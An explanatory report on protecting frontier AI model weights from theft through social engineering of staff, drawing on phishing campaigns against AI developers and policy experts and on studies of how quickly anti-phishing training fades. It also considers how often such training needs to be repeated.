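# Phishing simulations, one-off briefings and the people who can reach AI model weights: how long does resistance to social engineering last?

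## What are attackers after, and what is staff training meant to stop?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer starts with nearly random numbers, adjusts them over weeks or months of computation on huge amounts of data, and saves the result as a set of files. Anyone who copies those files and has enough suitable chips can run the model without the training data, the researchers or the budget that went into making it.

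A paying customer can only send questions to the developer's computers and receive answers, and the developer can refuse a request, look for signs of misuse or close the account. Those controls don't affect someone who holds the weights. That person can run the model in private and train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot get the copy back. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, treats the theft and misuse of frontier models (the most capable ones of their time) together as the harm to prevent.

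Whoever steals a model's weights probably wants to use the model more than to sell access to it. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee allows an exception for an unreleased model that beat everything else on sale for its price. Banerjee presents this argument as a quick sketch, but if it is roughly right, the likeliest thief could spend months on a single employee without any prospect of income from the model.

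### The deceived employee and the disloyal one

An attacker can look for a flaw in the software around the weights, or for a person who already has access. Social engineering means getting access or information by deceiving people, whether by email, phone, chat, video or in person. Phishing is social engineering by message, usually to steal a login or install malicious software, and the false story in the message is called the lure. Most phishing goes to thousands of people at once. In a tailored attack, also called spear-phishing, the attacker writes for one person or a few, using facts about them.

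Security teams call anyone with authorised access an insider, a term that covers people with very little in common. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack*, from May 2024, listed nation-state spies alongside employees whom outsiders might dupe into sharing secrets, and noted that OpenAI had just advertised for an insider risk investigator. An engineer who sells the weights, or hands them over because somebody has threatened a relative, knows what they are doing, so teaching them to spot a forged sender address won't stop them. Vetting, support for staff under pressure and limits on what one person can copy might help. Anti-phishing training is for loyal employees who would refuse if they understood who was asking.

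### From one deceived person to the weights

Attackers who deceive an employee usually gain control of a device, a working login, or an approval. The employee is unlikely to email them the weights, so they still have to reach an account or machine that can read the files, and then copy them out unnoticed.

The May 2024 case that Axios covered was an attempt to compromise devices. *Security Brief*, by the email security company Proofpoint, describes a campaign against fewer than ten people, all of whom appeared to have a direct connection to one leading US AI organisation, which Proofpoint did not name. That October, OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) disclosed that the group behind the campaign had targeted OpenAI employees. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed support and attached an archive called "some problems.zip". Opening the shortcut file inside would have displayed a document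 of plausible error messages while installing a program called SugarGh0st in the background. SugarGh0st could run commands, take screenshots, record keystrokes and send files out. Proofpoint considered the malware unsophisticated and the targeting extremely precise.

OpenAI's security controls stopped the emails before they reached corporate mailboxes. The attackers had also written to personal accounts, and OpenAI called the whole attempt a failure but did not explain what happened to those messages. The episode is not evidence for or against training, because filters acted before any employee had to judge a message at work. It also does not establish that the attackers wanted weights. Proofpoint judged that they were probably after non-public information about generative AI, which would include weights and much else, and it declined to tie the campaign to a specific state objective with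 high confidence.

Attackers steal logins differently, and Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) documents a recent case. In July 2026 a China-aligned group that the company calls TA419 emailed American AI policy experts, posing as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. The first emails invited the reader to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to contribute to a Senate committee's report on export controls. They contained no malicious link, and the group sent one only to people who replied.

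Markovic (2026), in *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts*, describes where the link led. It opened a fake loading screen, then an imitation of OneDrive, Microsoft's file-sharing service, showing a folder of documents. Clicking on a document opened a fake Chrome login window drawn inside the attackers' page. The attackers' software relayed whatever the target typed to Microsoft's real servers, which would approve the login because the password and one-time code were correct. The software was built to keep the session cookie, a small piece of data that a website uses to recognise a browser that has already signed in. Anyone who holds that cookie can use the account without knowing the password.

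Otto (2026), in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation*, calls this by its usual name, an adversary-in-the-middle attack. It works against one-time codes because the victim supplies the code. A phishing-resistant login, such as a hardware security key, protects against it because an attacker cannot replay the login from a fake site.

In February 2026, the same group had impersonated a senior employee of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and asked an analyst at a US think tank for feedback on the military's use of Claude. The targets in these campaigns were policy experts, and nothing suggests that any of them could reach model weights. AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, reports that fewer than ten people in a handful of organisations were targeted. Proofpoint read this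 as "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". An attacker could use the same method against a developer's staff, and could just as easily borrow the name of a colleague whom the target would be pleased to hear from.

Proofpoint did not disclose whether anyone lost an account. One recipient, the former White House official Alex Engler, told Reuters that the invitation "felt slightly, nebulously off". Engler checked with others in the field and found that the sender was an impostor. That first email contained no malicious link to notice, so Engler had to rely on a vague doubt and the habit of asking someone.

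Mass phishing campaigns have relied on alarm and haste, whereas TA419 used flattery and was willing to wait for a reply. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) reports that over three days in April 2026, emails from senders styled "Anthropic Teams" and "Anthropic PBC" went to people at more than 2,000 organisations, warning that their Claude accounts had broken the rules and needed immediate action. Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) describes a campaign built on fake disciplinary cases, in which a PDF about the recipient's supposed conduct led to a page that stole logins.

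Attackers can gain access without malware or a stolen password if an employee approves their request. An employee might give a supposed colleague temporary access to a storage system, or reset the login of someone who claims to have lost a phone. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traces one form of this impersonation back to 2023. The impersonators use encrypted messaging apps, which company email filters don't cover. Some chat with their targets about current events, and some ask for a wire transfer.

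### Binance, October 2026

Attackers combined several such steps to steal about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The case is relevant to model weights in one important respect, in that only a limited number of Binance engineers had direct access to the wallets that held the coins. Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) describes the sequence, based mostly on the company's initial report.

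In June a member of the wallet team downloaded a software tool that the hackers had tampered with. They had advertised the malicious version so that it appeared above the real one in a search engine. Binance noticed, replaced the device and changed the credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what that employee and others on the team did. In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed at a company that did not exist. The process included a video meeting with its supposed chief executive, and the engineer downloaded a malicious code repository. On 20 October the attackers used the compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. On 29 October they used one developer's machine and the other's stolen credentials to start the theft. The first 233 million units of the currency XRP left in four minutes,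 and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours later.

The FBI has blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejects the accusation. Binance also reported detecting and preventing 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats during 2026. Its staff and systems therefore had plenty of practice, but the attackers needed only one line of attack to work.

As Reuters describes the two deceptions, one was a search result and the other was a recruitment approach that ended in a coding task, which engineers ordinarily get from prospective employers. Neither was the kind of phishing email that employers usually imitate in tests. The September target was not disloyal in any sense that should concern a security team, but a person interviewing elsewhere has an obvious reason not to ask colleagues whether the other company seems genuine. Cleaning up after the first break-in did not undo it, because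 the attackers still knew who did what.

Binance found out quickly because the stolen coins were gone. A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer may have nothing to notice except unusual traffic.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an attacker stealing a frontier model's weights by deceiving an employee. That is somewhat reassuring, but a victim might not detect or disclose such a theft. The risk is inferred from other attacks. Attackers have tried to infect the computers of an AI developer's staff, they put real work into impersonating people in the AI field, and elsewhere they have succeeded against a small group of people with valuable access.

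### Briefings, simulations and how studies score them

Employers mostly choose between two kinds of training, or combine them. A one-off briefing is a single talk, course or leaflet about social engineering, with no planned follow-up. It is cheap, and a good speaker can cover fake recruiters and phone calls as easily as email. Its weakness is that it depends entirely on retention, which is how much of the training's effect remains after a given time. In the Binance case, roughly four to five months passed between the first deception and the theft.

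The alternative is a recurring phishing simulation. The employer sends staff a harmless imitation of a phishing message and repeats the exercise with new lures, perhaps monthly or quarterly. Anyone who clicks immediately sees a page of teaching material, a method researchers call embedded training. The idea is that people learn best just after noticing a mistake, and that the next test arrives before they forget the lesson. The risk is habituation, in which people respond less to a signal after meeting it many times. A study needs a control group that gets the same messages but no training to separate the effect of the teaching from the effect of being tested.

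Studies report two main outcomes. The failure rate is the share of people tested who click, comply or give up a login. Researchers define failure differently, and click rates are not comparable with rates of password entry because many people click and then stop. The report rate is the share who tell the security team about the message. One rate can change without the other, because an employee who deletes a suspicious email has neither failed nor reported. Deleting the email protects that employee but doesn't warn colleagues who later receive the same message.

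Both measures suit the mass campaigns better than the tailored ones. TA419's first email contained nothing to click, and the mistake that mattered was replying. A simulation that counted only clicks would have recorded anyone who replied as having passed.

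## How long does a one-off briefing last?

To measure retention, researchers have to test people before a briefing, soon after it, and again weeks or months later. Ideally they also have a control group, because an unusually convincing lure or a phishing scare in the news can shift everyone's results. No study below does all of this for a one-off briefing. In *Phish me once, shame on you; phish me twice, shame on me*, Luo estimates from earlier research that employees typically take one to six months to forget anti-phishing training. An experiment with phone calls suggests that they take less than two weeks.

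### Phone calls and office keys

In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (2016), Bullée, Montoya and colleagues tried a technical support scam by phone on 48 academic staff at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, from PhD candidates to associate professors. Four bachelor's students made the calls on a single Monday. The callers told each target that their computer was sending out spam, that the callers had already fixed the same problem for three other people that morning, and that the fix would take two or three minutes. The target had to follow a link to an address resembling the university's own, enter an employee number, download a program and run it. The researchers counted anyone who installed the program as having complied.

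Some staff had received a briefing. Departmental secretaries, who did not know about the experiment, emailed them a leaflet on how scammers work and what to do about them, and handed out card holders printed with "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents." The researchers chose departments at random, so that a third of the potential targets got the material two weeks before the calls, a third one week before, and the rest not at all.

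Of the 26 people whom Bullée and colleagues counted as unbriefed, 12 installed the program (46%). Only 1 of the 11 people briefed a week earlier did (9%), but 6 of the 11 briefed two weeks earlier did (55%). The researchers concluded that awareness campaigns reduce vulnerability only in the short term.

Groups of eleven are too small to settle that. The paper reports a p-value of 0.031 for the one-week group against the unbriefed group, and 0.022 for one week against two. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.) Both figures come from a chi-squared test, an approximation that becomes unreliable in groups this small. Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability without approximating, gives 0.057 and 0.063. If one more person in the one-week group had installed the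 program, the first p-value would have been about 0.11 even with the chi-squared test.

The way the researchers sorted participants is also a problem. After each call they asked whether the person remembered the leaflet or card holder, and they moved anyone who did not into the unbriefed group. If the people who answered the phone were still split into the planned thirds, the secretaries had sent the material to about ten of the 26 "unbriefed" people. The briefed groups therefore contained only people who had paid enough attention to remember the briefing, which probably makes it look more effective than it was. The recoding also makes the two-week result more surprising, because all six people who installed the program remembered receiving a warning about scammers but apparently did not connect it with the helpful caller.

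The same research group tested a bolder request in *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues. In it, 31 people playing the offender visited 118 employees in their offices and asked them to hand over their keys. According to *Psychological manipulation*, Bullée's summary for CREST, a British security research centre, 37% of the staff who had received information about scams handed over their keys, against 59% of those who had not. The advantage disappeared when more time passed between the information and the visit.

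Bullée (2017), in *Experimental social engineering*, reports 162 people in the key experiment, more than three times as many as in the telephone one. The key experiment is therefore better evidence that the effect fades quickly, but it can't show when, because the length of the gap between briefing and test isn't given. The summary also puts compliance with the software request at 17% and 40%, where the telephone paper has 9% and 46%, perhaps because Bullée sorted the participants differently. Either way, a fresh briefing helped only partly, as more than a third of recently informed staff still gave a stranger the keys to their office.

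### Four weeks at Carnegie Mellon, and a quiz

*Results from "Help Us Protect the Carnegie Mellon Community from Identity Theft" study* (Blair, Cranor and Kumaraguru, 2009) reports an effect that lasted for 28 days at Carnegie Mellon University. The study tested embedded training, a short illustrated lesson, rather than a briefing, but it is included here because researchers often cite it as evidence that people remember such lessons.

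The team invited all students, faculty and staff, and 515 volunteered. On the first day, 52.3% of the 172 people in the control group clicked on a simulated phishing link, as did 48.4% of the 343 people in the training groups. On day 28, the rates were 44.2% in the control group and 24.5% in the training groups. The control group improved by eight percentage points without training, so the training accounts for roughly 16 of the 24 points by which the other groups improved. Trained people were still just as willing to click on links in genuine messages from the university's security office, so they had not simply stopped clicking on links.

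Those figures overstate what one lesson did. The 343 people include a group who could receive a second lesson on day 14, and anyone who did had been taught only two weeks before the day 28 test. That group also did better than the single-lesson group on some of the later tests. But only people who clicked saw the lesson, so the average includes many who never received it. *PhishGuru*, a thesis by Kumaraguru (2009), concludes that people retain knowledge "even after 28 days". Day 28 was the last test, so 28 days is a minimum.

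Zhang (2018), in *Knowledge Expiration in Security Awareness Training*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion over a similar period. Students in three sections of an introductory information systems course, each with about 150 people, took a 20-question quiz one week before a class on security and again straight after it. They took a final quiz 15, 30 or 45 days later, depending on their section.

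Average scores started at about 12.5 out of 20 in every section and rose to between 14.1 and 14.7 after the class. The final averages were 12.85 at 15 days, 12.78 at 30 days and 12.95 at 45 days. Zhang separated technical knowledge from application knowledge, which people need for ordinary computer use. Zhang concluded that the technical gains were gone within 15 days and the application gains within 30, and that the whole benefit "evaporates within a month".

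The 45-day section does not fit, because its final score was still significantly above its starting score. Zhang plausibly blames dropout, since only 74 students in that section completed all three quizzes, and those still attending late in the term were probably the keener ones. A worse problem is that the first two quizzes used identical questions and the last used different ones. Some of the initial jump may have come from seeing the same questions twice, and that part would have disappeared when the questions changed, whatever the students remembered. This would produce a sharp fall by day 15 and almost no change afterwards, as Zhang found. The expiry dates are therefore doubtful, and Zhang presents the work as a pilot.

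In a separate pilot, Zhang sent students a fake university bill a week after a six-week course of short lessons ended. About 10% of the trained students fell for it, compared with 20% of an untrained group. Zhang did not repeat the test later, so the result doesn't show how long the protection lasted.

### Four to six months

Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020) made the most thorough attempt to find out when a briefing's effect wears off, in *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*. They studied a compulsory tutorial at a German state surveying office with about 2,200 employees. Most sessions ran in October 2018. The tutorial lasted three to four hours and covered general security, phishing and passwords. Instructors showed example emails, asked someone in the audience to judge each one, and explained the answer.

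The researchers then sent different groups of employees an online test at different times, so that practice on an earlier test couldn't raise anyone's score at four months. Participation was voluntary, and the analysis covers 409 people. Each saw screenshots of 20 emails, half of them phishing, and marked every one as phishing or genuine.

The main score was d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a measure that rewards people for catching phishing emails but penalises them for false alarms:

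d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of phishing emails that a person identifies correctly, and F is the share of genuine emails that the person wrongly calls phishing. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Guessing gives a score of 0, while catching 80% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagging 20% of the genuine ones gives a score of 1.68.

The average was 1.11 before the tutorial, 2.13 directly afterwards, 1.60 at four months, 1.45 at six and 1.39 at eight. The four-month score was significantly above the starting level (p = 0.034), but the six-month and eight-month scores were not (p = 0.123 and 0.155). Employees caught 62% of the phishing emails before the tutorial, 80% straight after it and 71% four months later. Reinheimer and colleagues concluded that employers should remind staff after half a year.

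A significant improvement at four months but not at six does not show that the skill disappeared in between. The two scores differ by only 0.15, well within what chance would produce in groups of 34 and 37 people. With groups of that size, an improvement had to be at least about 0.44 to count as significant, so a tutorial that had kept 40% of its original effect would have failed the test. The evidence for improvement at four months is also weak, because the researchers did not correct for making several comparisons, and a standard correction would have removed the result's significance.

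Employees who received no reminder and were first tested at twelve months scored 1.55, higher than the groups tested at six and eight months. Their score just missed significance (p = 0.060). They may have learned about phishing from something else during the year, or the groups may have differed. Employees may have lost about half the benefit early and kept the rest, which was too small for the study to measure well. That explanation fits the scores at least as well as the benefit ending at six months.

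Some of the same researchers later tested the missing month, five months after training. In *Phishing awareness and education*, Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues (2022) turned the phishing material into an online course for university students, with exercises that they had to pass before moving on. The course took an average of about 108 minutes. The students caught 63% of phishing emails beforehand, 90% immediately afterwards and 85% five months later. Their recognition of genuine emails rose from 80% to 91% and then to 94%. Their average d′ rose from 1.28 to 2.66, then fell to 2.47.

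This apparently excellent retention is weak evidence, because only 20 of the 46 students who started the course finished the study, and the researchers could match the answers of just 16. They also paid participants, and the students judged the same screenshots all three times, which Reinheimer's employees mostly did not. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, wrongly lists the Berens study among those in which performance fell back to its starting level after four to five months, when Berens and colleagues found a clear improvement at five months.

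Results also varied widely between tricks, which the average doesn't show. Five months after the course, every student recognised a link that led to an unrelated address. Recognition of lookalike addresses, such as one missing a letter from the company's name, rose from 46% to 71% after the course and then fell to 42%. An attacker could use a lookalike address to impersonate a developer's login page.

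Reinheimer and colleagues also tested whether a reminder at six months could restore what employees had lost. They tried four kinds:

- a text with pictures, repeating the phishing part of the tutorial;
- a video presenting the same content as a story;
- two example emails with marked points that employees had to click on for explanations;
- a shortened text containing only the advice on spotting phishing emails.

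The first two required at least eight minutes, and the short text required at least three. A technical error also set the minimum for the interactive examples to three minutes, although employees typically spent about seven.

Employees reminded with the full text, the video or the interactive examples scored between about 1.6 and 1.8 straight afterwards. These scores were significantly above the starting level, by half to two-thirds of the tutorial's original gain. Those given the short text scored 1.56, which was not significantly above the starting level. At twelve months, employees who had seen the video six months earlier averaged 1.77, and those who had seen the interactive examples averaged 1.96. Employees without a reminder scored 1.43 if they had also taken the test at six months, and 1.55 if they had not.

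Reinheimer and colleagues report inconsistent results for the full text. They give its twelve-month score as 1.93 in one place and 1.86 in another. They also report a significant p-value of 0.009, but say in the discussion that the text reminder was not significantly better than the starting level. They recommend the video and the interactive examples, and the surveying office adopted both at six-month intervals.

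A reminder of a few minutes does seem to restore much of the effect of a half-day tutorial, which is useful to anyone paying for staff time. The evidence for the ranking of formats is much weaker. The twelve-month comparisons rest on 17 people for the text, 17 for the video and 12 for the interactive examples, and the researchers compared each group with employees tested before the tutorial, not directly with colleagues who had received no reminder.

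### Annual training at UC San Diego Health

All of those studies start from some initial improvement. Ho and colleagues looked for one in ordinary compulsory training and found no sign of it. UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, requires every employee to complete an annual online security course, with videos and quizzes, that focuses on social engineering. Each employee's renewal date depends on when they last completed the course, so on any given day some have just finished it and others did so eleven months ago.

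During 2023 the hospital system also sent simulated phishing emails in eight monthly rounds, mainly to test embedded training. Ho and colleagues used the results from 19,789 employees to check whether people clicked more as time passed since their annual course. They controlled for the lure, the month, the order in which people received the lures and how often each person had failed before.

It gave an odds ratio of 0.998 for every 30 days since training (95% confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000). The odds of failing are the probability of clicking divided by the probability of not clicking, so a ratio above 1 would mean that people became more likely to click as time passed. Compounded over a year, the estimate would lower a failure rate of 10% to about 9.8%. That change is trivial, and a fading benefit would raise the rate. Even overdue employees, who had last completed the course more than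 a year earlier, did not do noticeably worse than those who had completed it within the past month.

The simplest explanation is that the course never reduced clicking, so there was no benefit to fade, but the data don't rule out two others. A benefit that lasted indefinitely would also produce a flat line, and Ho and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison because everyone had to take the course. A benefit that lasted only a week or two, as at Twente, would be hard to see because the analysis groups employees by month, and few of them would have finished the course in the previous fortnight. New employees could also have hidden a modest benefit if they click more often than others. They take the course within weeks of joining, so they are overrepresented in the recently trained group, and the model did not adjust for length of service.

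A permanent benefit seems unlikely, because people in the other studies quickly lost what they had learned. A very short one is quite possible, but would be of little use to an employer that repeats the course once a year. Ho and colleagues also describe Back and Guerette's earlier study of 2,000 employees at an American research university, in which people who had completed awareness training were more likely to click than those who had not. The assignment was not truly random and up to six months may have passed before the test, so the study is weak evidence that training does harm, but it is another behavioural test in which a conventional course produced no visible protection.

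### Why the answers run from two weeks to six months

The table puts the studies in order of how long they found a benefit.

| Study | Training | People tested | Test | Result | How long the benefit lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compulsory annual online course | 19,789 hospital employees | Unannounced phishing emails; failure = clicking | Odds ratio 0.998 per 30 days since training | No benefit detected |
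| Bullée and colleagues (telephone) | Leaflet and card holder | 48 academic staff | Unannounced phone call; failure = installing software | 46% unbriefed; 9% at one week; 55% at two weeks | One week, gone by two |
| CREST (office keys) | Information about scams | 162 people in the whole experiment | Unannounced visit; failure = handing over keys | 59% uninformed; 37% informed | Gone after a longer gap |
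| Zhang | One class | 308 students at the final quiz | 20-question quiz | About 12.5 before; 14.1–14.7 after; 12.8–13.0 at 15–45 days | Under a month, by Zhang's reading |
| Blair and colleagues | One or two embedded lessons | 515 university volunteers | Simulated phishing emails; failure = clicking | Day 28: 44.2% control; 24.5% trained | At least 28 days |
| Reinheimer and colleagues | Tutorial of three to four hours | 409 public employees, including reminder groups | Judging 20 screenshots | Phishing caught: 62% before; 80% after; 71% at four months | Four months, not detectable at six |
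| Berens and colleagues | Online course of about 108 minutes | 16 students | Judging screenshots | Phishing caught: 63% before; 90% after; 85% at five months | At least five months |

The two longest durations come from tests in which people judged screenshots. They knew the test was about phishing and that they had to decide about every email, and the mouse pointer was already placed so that the link's real address showed. They only had to apply what they had learned. The staff at Twente first had to realise that there was a decision to make, while someone was offering to fix their computer. A person can remember what they learned for months and still not think to use it, as seems to have happened with the six people who remembered the leaflet.

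Reinheimer and colleagues knew about this weakness. They considered sending employees imitation phishing emails, but covering every trick at a realistic rate would have taken too long, and German employers may need permission from the works council. They described their screenshot test as a best case, so its results are most useful as an upper limit on how well employees spot phishing at work. People who miss a lookalike address when told to search for one are unlikely to catch it during a working day, and even those who pass the test may never check addresses at work.

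The kind of test doesn't explain everything. Carnegie Mellon's volunteers received phishing emails in their normal inboxes and still clicked less after four weeks, though they had agreed to join a study and were taught just after making a mistake. The amount of teaching also differed, from a leaflet at Twente to half a day at the surveying office. None of these researchers gave leaflet readers a screenshot test or phoned people who had taken the tutorial, so we can't tell how much of the gap between two weeks and six months comes from the test and how much from the teaching.

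About four or five months passed between the first deception at Binance and the theft. The evidence that a briefing still helps after that long comes entirely from tests using screenshots, nearly all of which contained a suspicious link or attachment. Berens and colleagues included one phishing email with neither, which asked the recipient to reply with personal and bank details if a contract cancellation was a mistake. Fourteen of the 16 students recognised it before the course, 13 did straight afterwards and 12 did five months later. TA419's first emails to AI policy experts also asked only for a reply.

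## Why does the effect fade, and how should reminders be spaced?

Staff may lose the benefit of a briefing because they forget what it taught, such as how to read a web address, or because they remember it but stop expecting an attack. Alternatively, they may never have applied the lessons at work, so there was no benefit there to lose.

If forgetting is the cause, people should get worse on every kind of test, including those where they know to look for phishing, and only teaching the material again should help. If the cause is a lapse in alertness, people should still do well when a researcher asks them to judge an email, but badly when a scammer phones unexpectedly. A bare reminder should then work about as well as a lesson. If people never applied the training, their quiz scores should rise, but they should do no better on unannounced tests, even the day after the course.

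Each explanation fits at least one result from the studies of briefings. Reinheimer and colleagues tested employees of a surveying office, who got worse at judging screenshots, which looks like forgetting. At Twente, people who remembered the leaflet still installed the caller's program, which fits either of the other two explanations. The hospital results from Ho and colleagues are what we would expect if staff never applied the course.

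### Forgetting, spacing and boosters

In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much of the learning survived after various delays. Most of the loss came early. A common formula for this forgetting curve is:

R(t) = e^(−t/S)

Here t is the time since learning, R(t) is the share of the original gain that remains, and e is the constant 2.718. S is the stability of the memory, in the same units as t. When t equals S, 37% of the gain remains, so a larger S means slower forgetting.

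Employees at the surveying office kept 48% of their initial gain in d′ at four months, so S is about 5.5 months. With that value, the formula predicts 33% at six months and 23% at eight, close to the actual 33% and 27%. But its prediction for twelve months is far too low, at 11%, when employees tested for the first time still had 43%. Psychologists often prefer a power function, which levels off more at long delays. One that passes through the same four-month score is more accurate at twelve months but less accurate at six and eight. A few dozen people at each point are too few to determine the shape of the curve.

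Repetition slows forgetting. People remember more from a given number of sessions when the sessions are spread out, which psychologists call the spacing effect. One explanation is that recalling something half-forgotten strengthens the memory more than going over something still fresh. In the formula, each well-timed repetition increases S, so the next one can come later.

*The spacing effect stands up to big data* reports the same pattern in ordinary workplace training, using records from 10,514 people. The longer people had to remember the material, the longer the best gap between repetitions was. An employer who wants knowledge to last a year should therefore leave longer gaps than one who needs it to last a month. However, the evidence is about recall of training content, not behaviour at work.

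Research on misinformation helps show what a reminder needs to contain. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments with 11,759 people. In the last one, participants watched a short video about manipulative emotional language, and some watched a second video as a booster nine days later. After 29 days, the researchers tested how well 2,220 people could tell manipulative social media posts from neutral ones.

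Immediately after the first video, viewers scored 0.44 points better than a control group. By day 29, this advantage had shrunk to 0.34 for viewers who had no booster, 0.36 for those who watched the original video again, and 0.38 for those whose booster warned of the threat but did not repeat the technique. For those whose booster repeated only the technique, it was 0.64. Maertens and colleagues describe this as keeping 100% of the original effect, but 0.64 is about 45% larger than 0.44.

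They conclude that memory matters more than motivation for how long protection lasts. However, watching the original video again improved recall slightly more than the technique-only booster did but protected people much less, which doesn't fit that conclusion neatly. The participants also knew they had to judge each post, so the experiment shares the main weakness of the screenshot tests.

### Staying alert for something rare

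People can be fairly good at spotting phishing when it is their only task. Participants in *It's the deceiver and the receiver* correctly judged about three in four of both the phishing and the genuine emails. But they chose to seek more information about only 8% of the phishing emails and 7% of the genuine ones. Alex Engler exposed the false invitation from TA419 by asking around.

Dealing with phishing is a tiny part of an employee's job, and people tend to miss a target more often when it appears rarely, which is called the low-prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when these appear in at most a tenth of the images they search. Studies have recorded miss rates as high as 30% among radiologists and 95% among baggage screeners.

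Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock measured the effect in email. Each participant handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of them were attacks. The attacks succeeded significantly more often at 1%, and accuracy fell along a roughly logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer. The security company Kaspersky points out that only 33 students took part. At 1%, each person faced three attacks, so if the groups were equal in size, the result for that condition rests on about 33 attacks.

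Later studies had mixed results. Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, also found that people became less able to distinguish phishing when it was rare, though their participants performed close to chance throughout. Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, used real emails with phishing rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%, and found no significant difference in miss rates. The effect is well established for searching images, but much less so for reading email.

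If it does apply to email, good filters may make staff worse at spotting the attacks that get through, because staff see fewer attacks. Phishing simulations barely raise the share of emails that are attacks. Someone who receives 100 emails a working day gets about 2,000 a month, so a monthly simulation makes up 0.05% of the total, a twentieth of the lowest rate in Sawyer and Hancock's experiment. To counter the effect, simulations would have to make attacks seem more common than they are.

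Airport security already uses a version of this idea. Screening software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener that the weapon was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a similar method with students searching for a letter T among Ls. Adding 50 planted Ts to 250 ordinary trials helped the students find more of the rare real Ts without more false alarms.

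The benefit was limited to the kind of target planted. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and Becker and colleagues varied which letter they planted. When every planted letter was a T, students found more of the real Ts but did no better with the Os. Searching for letters is very different from spotting phishing, but the result suggests that a programme of fake parcel notices might not prepare people for a fake recruiter.

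Greater suspicion can also have a drawback. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) trained people on sets of emails in which 25%, 50% or 75% were phishing, then tested them on new sets in which 20% were. Those who had seen more phishing in training caught more of it in the test but also wrongly flagged more genuine emails.

### Lesson, reminder or threat?

Embedded training gives employees a lesson and tells them they have just failed a test, which often leaves them somewhat worried about what their employer will do next. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to find out which of these accounts for its effect. They studied 4,554 employees, in jobs ranging from logistics to management, at a Swiss company with about 60,000 staff. Over six weeks in 2021, each employee received three simulated phishing emails, at least two weeks apart. Employees failed a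 test if they submitted login details to the imitation site.

The researchers assigned employees to nine groups at random. Three of them bear on this question:

- Employees in the training group who failed a test immediately saw a page that explained the mistake and offered further lessons.
- Those in the warning group saw no lesson after a first failure. The next morning they received an email saying that another failure would mean compulsory training, with their manager in copy.
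- The company told the control group nothing, not even that they had failed.

Among people who failed at least once, ten in the control group (7.9%) fell for all three emails, compared with one in the training group (0.7%) and two in the warning group (1.5%). The training and warning groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave up login details, and the warning group clicked on fewer links. The company also sent some employees the training page the morning after a failure, and this worked as well as showing it immediately, which counts against the idea that people learn best right after a mistake.

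Interviews with 25 employees support this. Most of those who had failed at least twice remembered the training page, but almost none had read it. Some lacked time, and others closed it once they realised the email had been a test. The few who read it said they already knew the rules. One of them, who had failed all three tests, said "the effectiveness lies in the repetition".

Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder and that "what fades is the participants' alertness". Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Fading is an inference, because the experiment lasted only six weeks and did not follow any group until the benefit disappeared. The warning email also contained a threat and went to the employee's manager, so a plain reminder might have done less. These employees had already received training when they joined, yearly refreshers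 and years of simulated phishing, so one more page could hardly have taught them much. People who have never heard of a fake login window may still need the lesson.

The results from Maertens and colleagues and from Lain and colleagues are compatible if protection has two parts. People have to know what to look for, and repeating the content preserves that knowledge. They also have to suspect that something is wrong while busy with something else, and a short prompt seems to be enough for staff who already know the rules. Prompts can also appear beside the message itself, where they require little memory or vigilance. Sarno (2020), in *Does One Bad Phish Spoil the Whole Email Load?*, found that phishing tips embedded in the email task improved performance.

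### How often to repeat it

Suppose that a briefing protects people fully for a time w and then not at all, and that the employer repeats it every T. People are then protected for a fraction w/T of the time, or 100% if w is longer than T. The table applies this formula to the shortest and longest values of w that the studies of briefings suggest.

| Interval between briefings (T) | w = 1 week | w = 2 weeks | w = 4 months | w = 6 months |
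|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2% | 4% | 33% | 50% |
| Six months | 4% | 8% | 67% | 100% |
| Three months | 8% | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| One month | 23% | 46% | 100% | 100% |

Even if protection lasts six months, the most generous assumption, annual training leaves staff unprotected for half the year. A patient attacker who makes three attempts at independent random times would then have a seven in eight chance of making at least one while staff are unprotected. If protection lasts only two weeks, an employer would need 26 briefings to cover the whole year.

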